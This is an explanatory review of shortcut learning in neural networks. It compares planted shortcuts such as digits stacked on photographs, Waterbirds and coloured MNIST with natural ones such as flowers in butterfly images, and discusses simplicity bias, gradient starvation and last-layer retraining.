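# How correlation strength, redundancy and partial predictiveness decide whether neural networks learn the harder feature: planted and natural shortcuts compared

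## How does a planted shortcut differ from one found in natural data?

A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, a definition that goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks that were supposed to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens, which differed from hospital to hospital, instead of signs of the disease. The tokens are a natural shortcut, a cue that became correlated with the label through the way the data arose. Much of what researchers know about shortcuts comes from planted ones, which an experimenter inserts into a dataset with a chosen relation to the label.

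A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Gradient training starts from random or previously trained weights and runs labelled examples through the network. A loss function measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true labels. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. A feature is any property of the input that carries information about the label, such as an animal's colour or outline. The loss depends only on the predictions, so a network that relies on the animal has the same loss as one that relies on the background if their predictions match.

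Whether a network learns the shortcut or the harder feature depends partly on simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to find simple functions first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a classifier for white swans and bears. Colour alone would classify everything correctly except polar bears, while shape would do better but needs a more complicated function. The bias is often useful because simple rules tend to carry over to new examples from the same source, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. It becomes a problem when new examples come from a different source and the simple rule no longer holds.

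The easy cue is the feature a given network learns sooner. The harder feature is the one it learns later, and is meant to decide the label. Many papers call the two features "spurious" and "core", words that mix a fact about learning speed with a human judgement about what the task is.

### A digit on a photograph, a butterfly on a flower

Shah and colleagues built one of the best-known planted shortcuts by combining handwritten digits from MNIST with small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Each image in one class has a zero above a car, and each image in the other has a one above a truck. Either the digit or the photograph is enough to give the label. The digits are much easier to tell apart because a straight-line boundary can separate zeros from ones, whereas separating cars from trucks takes a more elaborate function. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training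 is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used the same construction but let the digit match the label on 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

A natural counterpart appears in ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, where most images labelled "butterfly" also show flowers. Kirichenko and colleagues note this pattern and credit it to *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). Singla and Feizi also tested whether a network uses the flowers. They took the 65 butterfly images that most strongly activated a flower-detecting unit and added mild noise to the flower regions. A standard network's accuracy fell by 21.54 percentage points, or 14 images out of 65. Those 65 images are about 5% of a typical class, and the selection favours conspicuous flowers. The drop therefore measures how much the network relies on flowers when they are prominent, not how often flowers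 appear.

The flower differs from the digit in almost everything an experimenter would normally control. Some butterfly photographs have no flower, and in others it may fill the frame or be blurred in a corner. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts the images within a class by how strongly such cues are present. Flowers also appear in other classes, so a flower narrows down the label but doesn't determine it. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports that ImageNet's bee images often show flowers, usually much larger than the bee, and *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) treats flowers as a cue that bees share with hummingbird feeders, whose parts imitate flowers.

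### What an experimenter can vary

Predictivity is the share of examples whose label one can guess correctly from one feature alone. It needs a baseline because even a useless feature scores 50% when two classes are equally common. In Waterbirds, a planted dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, one class makes up 77% of the training images, so always guessing that class scores 77%.

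"Most butterflies appear with flowers" gives the share of butterfly pictures that contain flowers, but predictivity depends on the share of flower pictures that show butterflies. If bees appeared with flowers just as often, flowers would not help tell the two apart, however common they were. In the stacked images with perfect agreement, both shares are 100%, so the distinction doesn't matter.

When the easy cue is present in every example, the agreement rate r is the share of training examples in which it indicates the right label, and the conflict rate q = 1 - r is the share in which it indicates the wrong one. Waterbirds has 240 mismatched backgrounds among 4,795 training images, so q is 5%. The original stacked images have q = 0. Mucsányi and colleagues call such datasets "diagonal" and observe that the intended feature cannot be identified without further information, because it and the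 easy cue both predict every training label correctly. A single conflicting example is enough in principle to distinguish them, but training will not necessarily make use of it.

Prevalence is the share of examples that carry an informative value of the cue. Builders of planted datasets usually pair each class with its own value of the cue, such as a zero for cars and a one for trucks, so prevalence is 100%. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* that this design leaves out neutral examples, which have no informative cue. Natural data contain these as well as examples on which the cue agrees or conflicts with the label.

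Redundancy is the degree to which two features predict the same labels on the same examples, and the predictivity of each feature does not determine it. Suppose two features are each right 95% of the time. If they fail on the same examples, the second adds nothing to the first. If they fail independently, they disagree on 9.5% of examples, and those disagreements identify doubtful cases that neither feature could identify alone.

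"Redundancy" has a second meaning in this literature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses it for repeating one feature within the input or giving it more pixels, which this report calls replication. Doubling the size of the digit doesn't change how informative it is or how redundant it is with the photograph below it. It may change the digit's availability, meaning how easily a network extracts and uses it, apart from how predictive it is.

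The last parameter, the difference in difficulty between the two features, includes availability and has no agreed unit. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from one feature. A simple threshold needs one piece, and a feature whose classes alternate in bands needs more. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measure difficulty by the computation that gradient training needs. One of their features is a parity, the product of d numbers that are each +1 or -1, and the computation needed to learn it grows exponentially with d. Hermann and colleagues vary availability directly, by scaling a feature up or by burying it under layers of nonlinear transformation. The three approaches may rank a pair of features differently, so a feature is easy only relative to a particular network and training method.

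### Unlearned, or learned but unused

Suppression means that a network learns or uses the harder feature less because the easy cue is present. Showing suppression requires a comparison with the same network trained without the cue, since a network may do badly on car-and-truck photographs just because they are hard to classify, regardless of what is placed above them.

Suppression can also take two forms that look alike in the network's predictions. The network may never develop an internal representation of the harder feature, or it may develop one that gets too little weight to outweigh the easy cue in the final layer, which combines internal features into a prediction.

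Worst-group accuracy reveals failures that average accuracy hides. An evaluator sorts the test examples into groups by label and cue value (in Waterbirds, each type of bird on each type of background) and reports the accuracy on the group with the lowest score. A network that uses only an easy cue with r = 95% gets 95% on test data with the same mixture, but 0% on the groups where the cue conflicts with the label. However, worst-group accuracy measures what the network's predictions use, so a score of zero is compatible with either form of suppression.

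Decoded accuracy helps show whether a network has failed to learn the harder feature or has learned it but does not use it. To measure it, the evaluator freezes the network and trains a simple classifier to predict the harder feature from the network's internal features, using data in which all groups are equally common. If worst-group accuracy is low but decoded accuracy is close to that of a network trained on the harder feature alone, the network has learned the feature but does not use it. If both are low, the network has not learned the feature, or at least not in a form that a simple classifier can read.

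Blanking out the easy cue at test time may not remove its influence in the stacked images, although the method looks more direct. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that an empty top half resembles a one more than a zero, because a one has fewer white pixels, so the network can still use the digit half to classify the image. Decoding also has a weakness, because some features can be partly decoded from a network with random weights, as Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen found in 2020 experiments that Shah and colleagues discuss. A decoding score therefore means little without an untrained network for comparison.

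In their 2022 experiments on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version without any mismatched backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when the same birds appeared against plain grey, so the network could recognize the birds. However, much of that ability may have come from its earlier training on ImageNet, so the result is weak evidence about what training on the planted data teaches. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) similarly concluded that training methods designed to protect the worst group succeed mainly by improving the last layer, not the features beneath it. In 2024 Qiu and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and tracked use and decodability separately throughout training. They found that the easy cue and the harder feature occupy largely separate sets of neurons, which helps explain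 how reweighting the last layer can change one without disturbing the other.

### How much the easy cue leaves to learn

Predictivity, conflicts and prevalence all affect how much a network could still gain from the harder feature. A single quantity captures that gain. For label Y, easy cue S and harder feature C, the remaining information is

H(Y|S) - H(Y|S,C).

H(Y|S) is the average uncertainty about the label Y once the easy feature S is known, and H(Y|S,C) is the average uncertainty once the harder feature C is known as well. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

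Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. With logarithms to base 2, H(Y|S) is the lowest average loss that any network can reach using the easy cue alone, and H(Y|S,C) is the lowest it can reach using both features. The remaining information is the difference between the two, so it is the most that adding the harder feature can lower that minimum loss. It does not measure how quickly training achieves that reduction, and on a finite training set a network can also lower its loss by memorizing individual examples.

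The table works out four cases with two equally common classes and a harder feature that is always right, so that H(Y|S,C) is zero.

| Easy cue | Wrong on | Uninformative on | Predictivity | Remaining information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Sometimes wrong | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.286 bits |
| Visibly ambiguous on some examples | 0% | 10% | 95% | 0.1 bits |
| Present in 15% of examples | 0% | 85% | 57.5% | 0.85 bits |

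The second and third cues have the same predictivity, because a guess on the ambiguous 10% is right half the time. But the cue that is sometimes wrong leaves almost three times as much information for the harder feature to supply. A network can't tell which examples this cue gets wrong, so the best it can do with the cue alone is to give the indicated label 95% probability on every example. Its loss is then 0.074 bits on each example where the cue is right and 4.32 bits on each one where it is wrong, an average of 0.286. With the ambiguous cue, the network can recognize the doubtful examples, so it can be certain on the other 90% and have a loss of one bit on each doubtful one, an average of 0.1.

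Two well-known experiments use features that are 95% predictive but imperfect in different ways, so predictivity alone does not distinguish them. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, the digit agrees with the class 95% of the time and is otherwise wrong. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, a tenth of the "noisy linear" feature's values fall in a narrow middle band where they do not indicate the class.

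The fourth cue's prevalence comes from a measurement by Kuang and colleagues on COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants, though real cues of that kind are not always right where they appear. The third and fourth cues both follow the rule that, when a cue is never wrong, the remaining information equals the share of examples on which the cue is uninformative, whether it is blurred or missing there.

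Flowers would fit the fourth row less well, because no matching cue marks the other class. If 15% of all images show a flower and all of those are butterfly images, the lack of a flower is weak evidence for the other class. Predictivity then rises to 65%, but the remaining information falls only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83 bits.

The same table also shows how redundant the two features are. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) splits the information that two features jointly give about a label into the part they share, the part unique to each, and a synergistic part that appears only when both are known. The remaining information is the harder feature's unique part plus the synergistic part. In these four cases the label carries one bit and the easy cue has no unique information, so the shared part is one bit minus the remaining information,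 or 1, 0.714, 0.9 and 0.15 bits from top to bottom. The paper proposes the easy cue's unique information as a measure of how spurious a dataset is. All four rows score zero on this measure, so it can distinguish datasets only when the harder feature is imperfect.

The original stacked images, in the first row, are extreme in several ways at once. The easy cue never conflicts with the label, appears in every image, is fully redundant with the photograph, and is far easier to learn. The flower is not extreme in any of these ways. If a network trained on the stacked images fails to learn or use the photograph, any of these properties, or some combination of them, could be causing the suppression.

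## What does a network do when an easy cue and a harder feature both predict every label?

Shah and colleagues found in 2020 that networks relied on the digit and made no measurable use of the photograph in the original stacked images, where each feature alone predicts every label. They saw the same pattern in artificial data, where they could set the difficulty of each feature exactly.

### Lines and slabs

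Each artificial example is a list of 50 numbers, and each number is a feature that alone is enough to classify the example. In a linear feature, the positive class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the negative class between -1 and -0.1, so a threshold at zero separates them. In a k-slab feature, the two classes alternate in k separate bands, so a classifier that uses a five-slab feature has to switch its answer four times as the value rises. Difficulty is measured in linear pieces, with one for a linear feature, four for a five-slab feature and six for a seven-slab feature.

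One dataset combined a linear feature with 49 five-slab features, and another combined a five-slab feature with 49 seven-slab features. Shah and colleagues randomly rotated the data before training, so no feature lined up with a single network input.

To find out which features a trained network relied on, they replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from another randomly chosen example. The scrambled feature keeps its usual range of values but loses its connection with the label. A digit, for example, is replaced with another ordinary digit rather than a blank half-image. Their main score was the AUC, which measures how well the network's outputs rank positive examples above negative ones. A perfect ranking scores 1.0 and a random one 0.5.

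Scrambling all the complex features at once left the AUC at 1.0, while scrambling the one simple feature lowered it to 0.5. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result. Scrambling the complex features also hardly changed the networks' raw scores, so those features were not adding confidence either. The result held for a wider network with 2,000 hidden units on data with 249 complex features and one simple one.

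After Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the slabs. The simple feature, rather than the difficulty of the slabs, had therefore kept networks from using them. Which feature the networks used depended on its difficulty relative to the others. They did not use five-slab features next to a linear one, but relied entirely on a five-slab feature next to seven-slab ones. When all the features were five-slabs, networks with different random starting weights came to rely on different ones.

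*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that relative difficulty had a similar effect in stacked images whose planted cue always matched the label. Accuracy on images without the cue fell to about 50% when the cue was easier than the intended feature, but stayed above 98% when the cue was harder. The half of each test image that would have held the cue was blank, so the 50% may partly reflect how the networks responded to an empty half.

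In the artificial data, networks relied on the simple feature alone under every training setup that Shah and colleagues tried. The setups included three optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), four activation functions, dropout, penalties on large weights, and starting weights ten times smaller or larger than usual. Training stopped once the loss fell below 0.01, so these results don't cover networks trained far beyond the point of fitting the data.

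### Is the photograph unlearned or unused?

Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 stacked images. Scrambling the digits lowered the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.53, while scrambling the photographs left it at 1.00, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. The pattern was the same when the digits were ones and fours, and when the photographs showed aeroplanes and ships.

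The scrambling test measures only whether a network uses a feature, so in 2022 Kirichenko and colleagues also measured decoded accuracy. They kept zeros and ones in the top half of each image and varied what the bottom half showed. When the two halves agreed perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Decoded accuracy was still high when the bottom half showed sevens and nines, or coats and dresses, so the network had learned the harder feature without using it, but it was not high for cars and trucks, where the gap in difficulty is largest.

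Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a small fully connected network on the same cars and trucks. Switching the digits to those of the other class raised the error rate to nearly 100%, and switching the photographs had no effect. Training with Muon, a newer optimizer that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features, did not change this.

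Yunis then trained a series of new networks on the same images. After each round, the training program barred the next network from using the three strongest directions in each weight matrix. Training error stayed near zero, but in late rounds switching the photographs led to an error rate above 60%. A network of this kind could therefore fit the training data while relying on the photographs, but ordinary training did not produce that reliance.

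Decoding accuracy changed much less than use did. A classifier identified the vehicle from the early networks with 65.1% accuracy and from the late ones with 69.3%. Yunis cautions that both figures are probably too high, because the decoding classifier had almost as much capacity as the original network. Even so, the early networks seem to have contained some information about the photographs that they did not use in their predictions.

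### A proof for a small network

Shah and colleagues also proved that suppression occurs in a simplified version of their artificial data. One input is +1 for the positive class and -1 for the negative class. A second input, a three-slab feature, is 0 for the negative class and randomly +1 or -1 for the positive class. The remaining d - 2 inputs are noise.

The network has one hidden layer of k units, each outputting zero unless its weighted input is positive. Only the first-layer weights change during training, and they start at very small random values. Training uses large batches and the hinge loss, which drops to zero once an example is classified correctly by a fixed margin. The theorem also requires d to be large compared with √k log k, and the number of training examples to be at least on the order of d².

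Under these assumptions, a fixed number of training steps brings the error on new examples close to zero with high probability. Each hidden unit then has a weight of about 2/√k on the linear input, while its weight on the slab input is still about as small as at the start. The linear weight is larger by a factor of roughly √d, up to logarithmic factors.

A factor of √d can arise in the first training step. The linear input always has the same sign as the label, so every example that activates a unit changes the linear weight in the same direction. The slab input averages zero in both classes, so its weight changes only if the unit is active more often for +1 than for -1. That difference is only on the order of 1/√d, because the d - 2 noise inputs also affect when the unit is active.

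*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a harder feature that combines inputs by exclusive-or. Early in training, the shortcut has a much larger head start, and the harder feature grows slowly even though the shortcut is not yet holding it back.

### How confidence removes the gradient

A head start would only delay the harder feature if learning continued at the same pace. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explain how the delay can become permanent. Let m be the network's score in favour of the correct label, so that m is positive when the prediction is right. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy loss on that example is

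log(1 + e^(-m)),

and the size of its slope is 1/(1 + e^m). This equals one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

Each example's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by one minus the probability the network gives the correct label. The multiplier is the same for every feature, whether or not the feature helped with the prediction. At the start of training the probability is about 50%, so the multiplier is about 0.5. Once the digit has raised the probability to 99%, the multiplier is 0.01, and that image's training signal for the photograph is about 50 times weaker than at the start. Because the digit predicts the correct label on every training image, the signal fades on all of them.

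Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two versions of the data. In one version, no straight line separates the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that depended on both coordinates. In the other, a slight shift of the points let a straight line separate them with a gap of 0.1. The network then separated the classes using only the horizontal coordinate, even though this put the boundary very close to some points.

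The shift made it possible to classify every point from the horizontal coordinate alone. Before the shift, this was not possible, so some points continued to supply a gradient for learning the vertical coordinate. After it, longer training, a different optimizer and several common forms of regularization did not restore the curved boundary.

Pezeshki and colleagues got the network to learn a curved boundary with a wider margin by changing the loss. They replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on the square of the network's output scores. This discourages very confident predictions, so the multiplier can't shrink as far. The experiment supports their explanation because they changed only the penalty and kept the same separable data.

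Their theorem covers less than the explanation does. It describes a very wide network whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights, trained with cross-entropy and a weight penalty on two classes. A "feature" here is not something like a digit, but a direction in a mathematical decomposition of how the outputs depend on the weights. The theorem considers two slightly coupled features of unequal strength, s₁ and s₂. If z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

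dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

Strengthening one feature reduces the network's final response to the other. In an example with two data points, Pezeshki and colleagues held one feature's strength at 2 and raised the other's from 2 to 6, and the response to the first feature declined. The theorem shows that the response falls, but not that it reaches zero.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. It also cites evidence that gradient-free optimizers also favour simple solutions. One proposed reason, the volume hypothesis, is that simple solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones. If so, shrinking gradients are only part of the reason networks favour simple solutions.

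An experiment by Shah and colleagues helps separate these explanations, although they designed it for another purpose. They started with a network that already classified everything by its seven-slab features, then trained it on data that also contained a linear feature. If fading gradients were all that mattered, the network should have changed almost not at all. It kept using the slabs but also began to use the linear feature, possibly because its starting loss was not quite zero. When the starting weights were halfway between that network's and a random network's, the trained network relied entirely on the linear feature. Learning the harder feature first gives it some protection, but an easier cue can still replace one that is only partly learned.

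### Simplicity bias without planted features

All these experiments require knowing the features in advance. Counting linear pieces is also hard outside toy datasets, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) points out. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proposed a definition of simplicity bias that doesn't require naming the features.

The definition requires that a small number of directions in the input space almost fully determine the network's output. Replacing the rest of the input with that of a different example, as in the scrambling test, should barely change the output. A second network trained only on the rest must still reach high accuracy, which shows that the part the first network left unused was useful.

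Morwani and colleagues proved that this bias arises in a much broader class of datasets than Shah and colleagues' theorem covers. The inputs must be independent of one another given the label. Exactly one input must separate the classes linearly, by a margin of at least 1, and at least one other must separate them perfectly with a more complex boundary. The network has a single, infinitely wide hidden layer, and its initial weights are scaled so that it can learn new features. If training with cross-entropy converges, and some further technical conditions hold, the network depends only on the linear input, no matter how many other inputs also separate the classes perfectly.

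They also looked for the bias in photographs. They froze a network already trained on ImageNet and trained a small one-hidden-layer network on its 2,048 output features. The two-class task was to tell tench, a kind of fish, from English springer spaniels. For each task, they found the few directions that mattered most and scrambled either those directions or everything else.

| Dataset | Directions | Accuracy | Everything else scrambled | Directions scrambled | Second network, without those directions |
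|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench or spaniel | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |
| Stacked digits and photographs | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 99.0% |

The small networks' accuracy stayed high when everything outside a few input directions came from the wrong image. However, their raw scores changed by 25% to 39%, whereas the scores in Shah and colleagues' experiments hardly changed. The small networks therefore still depended slightly on the rest of the input.

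A single direction can also combine several cues. Any linear classifier for two classes multiplies each of the 2,048 features by a weight and adds the results, so it depends on exactly one direction, no matter how many visible properties contribute to it. Kirichenko and colleagues mention that most tench photographs in ImageNet show someone holding the fish, and a single direction could combine the fish, the hands and the background. The results for natural photographs therefore do not show that the network relied on one cue and ignored the others.

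The information in the frozen features was highly redundant. On the tench and spaniels, the second network performed almost as well as the first, and the less accurate of the two misclassified about 79% of the images that the other misclassified. On Waterbirds, this overlap was about 85%. Two networks trained independently on all the features had an overlap of about 96% on the tench and spaniels, so retraining from a new random start mostly reproduced the same solution.

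### Does the result carry over to natural data?

Shah and colleagues conjecture more broadly that the same bias underlies failures on natural data. Their experiments are strong evidence that when several features fit the labels equally well, the network relies on the easiest one, even when there are hundreds of others. But this is a special case, because the training labels then give no reason to prefer a harder feature.

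*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression. A solution's total length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to record the labels once the rule is known. A complex feature is worth using only when it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the rule. When an easy cue is already in use, the most a harder feature can save is roughly the number of examples times the information about the label that remains once the cue is known. If the cue predicts every label, that information is zero, so more data of the same kind never makes the harder feature worth using.

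Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which a network learns from a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. The network can fit the whole book by following the arrows, and its loss would not improve if it also learned chess. They accept that relying on the arrows can be harmless, or even helpful, if the arrows also appear in every future game.

Shah and colleagues give a reason to use both features even if the cue never fails. In their artificial data, a classifier that averages all the features has a margin that grows with the square root of the number of features, so a small disturbance to one feature can't change its answer. A network that uses only the simple feature lacks this protection. They computed a single disturbance that tended to mislead a trained network when added to any stacked image, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit. The advantage of using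 both features can't be seen from the labels alone, and networks trained in the standard way did not gain it.

Most natural cues predict the label less reliably than the harder feature does. Flowers, for example, don't predict the label of many butterfly photographs. The network stays uncertain about those photographs, so the gradient for learning the butterfly itself does not fade. This is a reason to expect natural cues to suppress the harder feature less, but the early evidence is mixed. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the digit disagree with the label on 1% of training images, the cars and trucks became decodable with high accuracy. However, Shah and colleagues found that networks relied completely on a simple feature that was only 95% predictive, even though every slab feature beside it predicted the label perfectly.

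## How much changes when some training examples contradict the easy cue?

A few contradicting examples are enough to change what a network learns from the stacked images. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, from random weights on three versions of these images, with sevens and nines, clothes or vehicles below the easy digit. When the easy digit always agreed with the image below it, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three versions.

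At conflict rates of 1% and 5%, the networks learned all three harder features well. Worst-group accuracy rose on ordinary test images and especially on images with the digit blacked out. Decoded accuracy came close to that of a network trained and tested on the bottom half alone. The networks trained for 500 passes through the data, so even a rare conflicting image contributed to the gradient 500 times.

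### Coloured digits at five agreement rates

Kirichenko and colleagues varied the agreement rate more finely, using coloured handwritten digits. The dataset has five classes, each a pair of digits (such as 0 and 1), and each class is assigned one of five colours. The agreement rate r is the share of images in a class that have its assigned colour. Each of the other images has one of the remaining four colours, chosen at random. They trained a small convolutional network for only five passes through the data, three times at each rate.

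| Agreement rate r | Conflict rate q | Remaining information | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 1.12 bits | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.67 bits | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.39 bits | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 0.06 bits | 0% | 80.4% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0 bits | 0% | 77.3% |

The remaining information is calculated assuming that the five classes are equally common and that digit shape always determines the class. Ordinary training reached 94.5% when colour and class were unrelated.

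With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy falls steadily as contradictions become rarer and reaches zero before they disappear. MNIST has 60,000 training images, of which Kirichenko and colleagues held back a tenth, so a conflict rate of 0.5% still leaves about 270 contradicting images. These cover 20 mismatched combinations of class and colour, with about 14 images for each. The stacked images have only two mismatched combinations, and training on them lasted a hundred times as many passes. Either difference could help explain why a 1% conflict rate was enough there. The networks and features also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the causes.

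The last column comes from Kirichenko and colleagues' deep feature reweighting. After ordinary training, they replace only the final layer and fit the new one to held-out images, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The resulting worst-group accuracy is a decoded accuracy.

Comparing the two columns shows how much accuracy the network loses by underusing the digit shapes and how much it loses by representing them less well. At r = 0.95, accuracy after ordinary training is 53.7 points below the 94.5% reached without a colour cue, and training a new last layer recovers 50.8 of those points. Most of the loss therefore comes from features that the network computes but gives too little weight. As the conflict rate falls from 20% to zero, the part that retraining can't recover grows from 0.7 to 17.2 points. Rarer contradictions make the network both use the digit shapes less and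 represent them less well, but the effect on use is far larger.

Waterbirds shows a similar pattern. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the background matched the bird in half of the training images, 73.8% when it matched in 95%, and 38.4% when it always matched. Yet all three networks recognized the birds about equally well on plain grey backgrounds. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the misleading cue, the scores were almost the same, at 93.2%, 77.4% and 36.1%.

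They found that a network can recognize the bird and still misclassify the picture because its score for the complete image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. When the two scores conflict, the larger one decides the answer.

However, worst-group accuracy depends on more than the conflict rate. On Waterbirds with 5% conflicts, Kirichenko and colleagues varied the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the batch size and whether images were randomly cropped and flipped. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. After they retrained the last layer, it ranged only from 88.0% to 93.1%. Decoded accuracy is therefore much less sensitive to the details of training than worst-group accuracy before retraining.

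### Does retraining the last layer show what training taught?

High decoded accuracy may come from features the network learned for another purpose. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top half of the stacked images alone, so they learned only to tell zeros from ones. They then froze each network and fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom half of complete images.

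These networks had never trained on the bottom half, but the new last layer classified sevens and nines with 92.5% accuracy and coats and dresses with 92.1%. For cars and trucks, accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Features that separate a round 0 from a straight 1 presumably also help separate other simple shapes.

At conflict rates of 1% and 5%, decoded accuracy was higher than these figures for all three kinds of image, so the networks had learned something about the harder half during training. At perfect agreement, it was higher only for sevens and nines, at 99% compared with 92%. For coats and dresses, it was about the same as in the control, so their high decoded accuracy is no evidence that the network learned anything from the clothes, even though it may look like a feature that was learned but not used.

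Kirichenko and colleagues did not report this control for the coloured digits, so some of the 77.3% at perfect agreement may come from features that a network would develop without learning to tell the digits apart. The rise to 91.6% when 5% of training examples contradict the cue is better evidence of learning, because the network and the length of training stayed the same.

Pretraining on ImageNet can inflate decoded accuracy even more. To measure this, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the usual procedure with two alternatives on both Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair, the easy cue is gender, and blond men make up only 1% of the images.

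| Training before the last layer is refitted | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset itself only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the decodable information about birds was in the network before it trained on any Waterbirds images. A network trained only on Waterbirds learned little that a new last layer could use, which Kirichenko and colleagues attribute to the dataset's small size. On CelebA, training from random weights produced better features for the task than pretraining on ImageNet did, even though the gender cue was present. Last-layer retraining is therefore good evidence that a network learned useful features from CelebA, but weak evidence that it learned them from Waterbirds.

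A better worst-group score also doesn't prove that the new last layer ignores the easy cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023) reproduced the improvement on Waterbirds and then applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant images do. For testing, they pasted patches onto half of the malignant images.

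| Test images | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. The low starting score is more likely due to the scarcity of malignant images, which make up only 12% of the training set, than to reliance on the patch, because the ordinary network did equally badly on malignant lesions with and without a patch. Retraining on equal groups moved predictions towards "malignant", and accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by 16.6 points.

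After retraining, accuracy on malignant lesions was 12.8 points higher on images with a patch than on those without one. A classifier that used only the lesion should not be more accurate on images with a patch, so the patch, or some trace of the pasting, probably still affected its output.

Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual units. Some units responded only to the patch, and retraining gave them zero weight. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, and retraining kept some of these. A linear last layer can raise or lower the weight of such a unit, but it can't separate the two responses. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not extend to other datasets.

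### When an easier cue displaces a more reliable feature

In the coloured digits, a conflict rate of 20% was enough for the network to make good use of the harder feature, but it was not enough in one experiment from *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020). Each input in that experiment was a list of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16. Extracting the difficult feature from the other 16 required an exclusive-or, which depends on whether its two inputs match, so neither is informative alone.

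Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, with the difficult feature matching the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy feature matched the label, from 50% (chance) to 100%. They then measured the network's reliance on each feature by testing it on data in which the other feature was uninformative.

The network could learn the difficult feature, since it relied on that feature when the easy one was nearly useless. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network switched to it before the two were equally reliable. At 80% predictivity, the network relied more on the easy feature, even though that feature was wrong twice as often as the difficult one.

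Unlike networks trained on the coloured digits, these networks mostly did not learn the displaced feature. A linear decoder could recover it reliably only from networks that also used it. Hermann and Lampinen also tried a more powerful decoder with a hidden layer, trained on 2,048 examples, but it did only slightly better. The input still contained the information, but neither decoder could reliably extract it from the last hidden layer of networks that did not use it.

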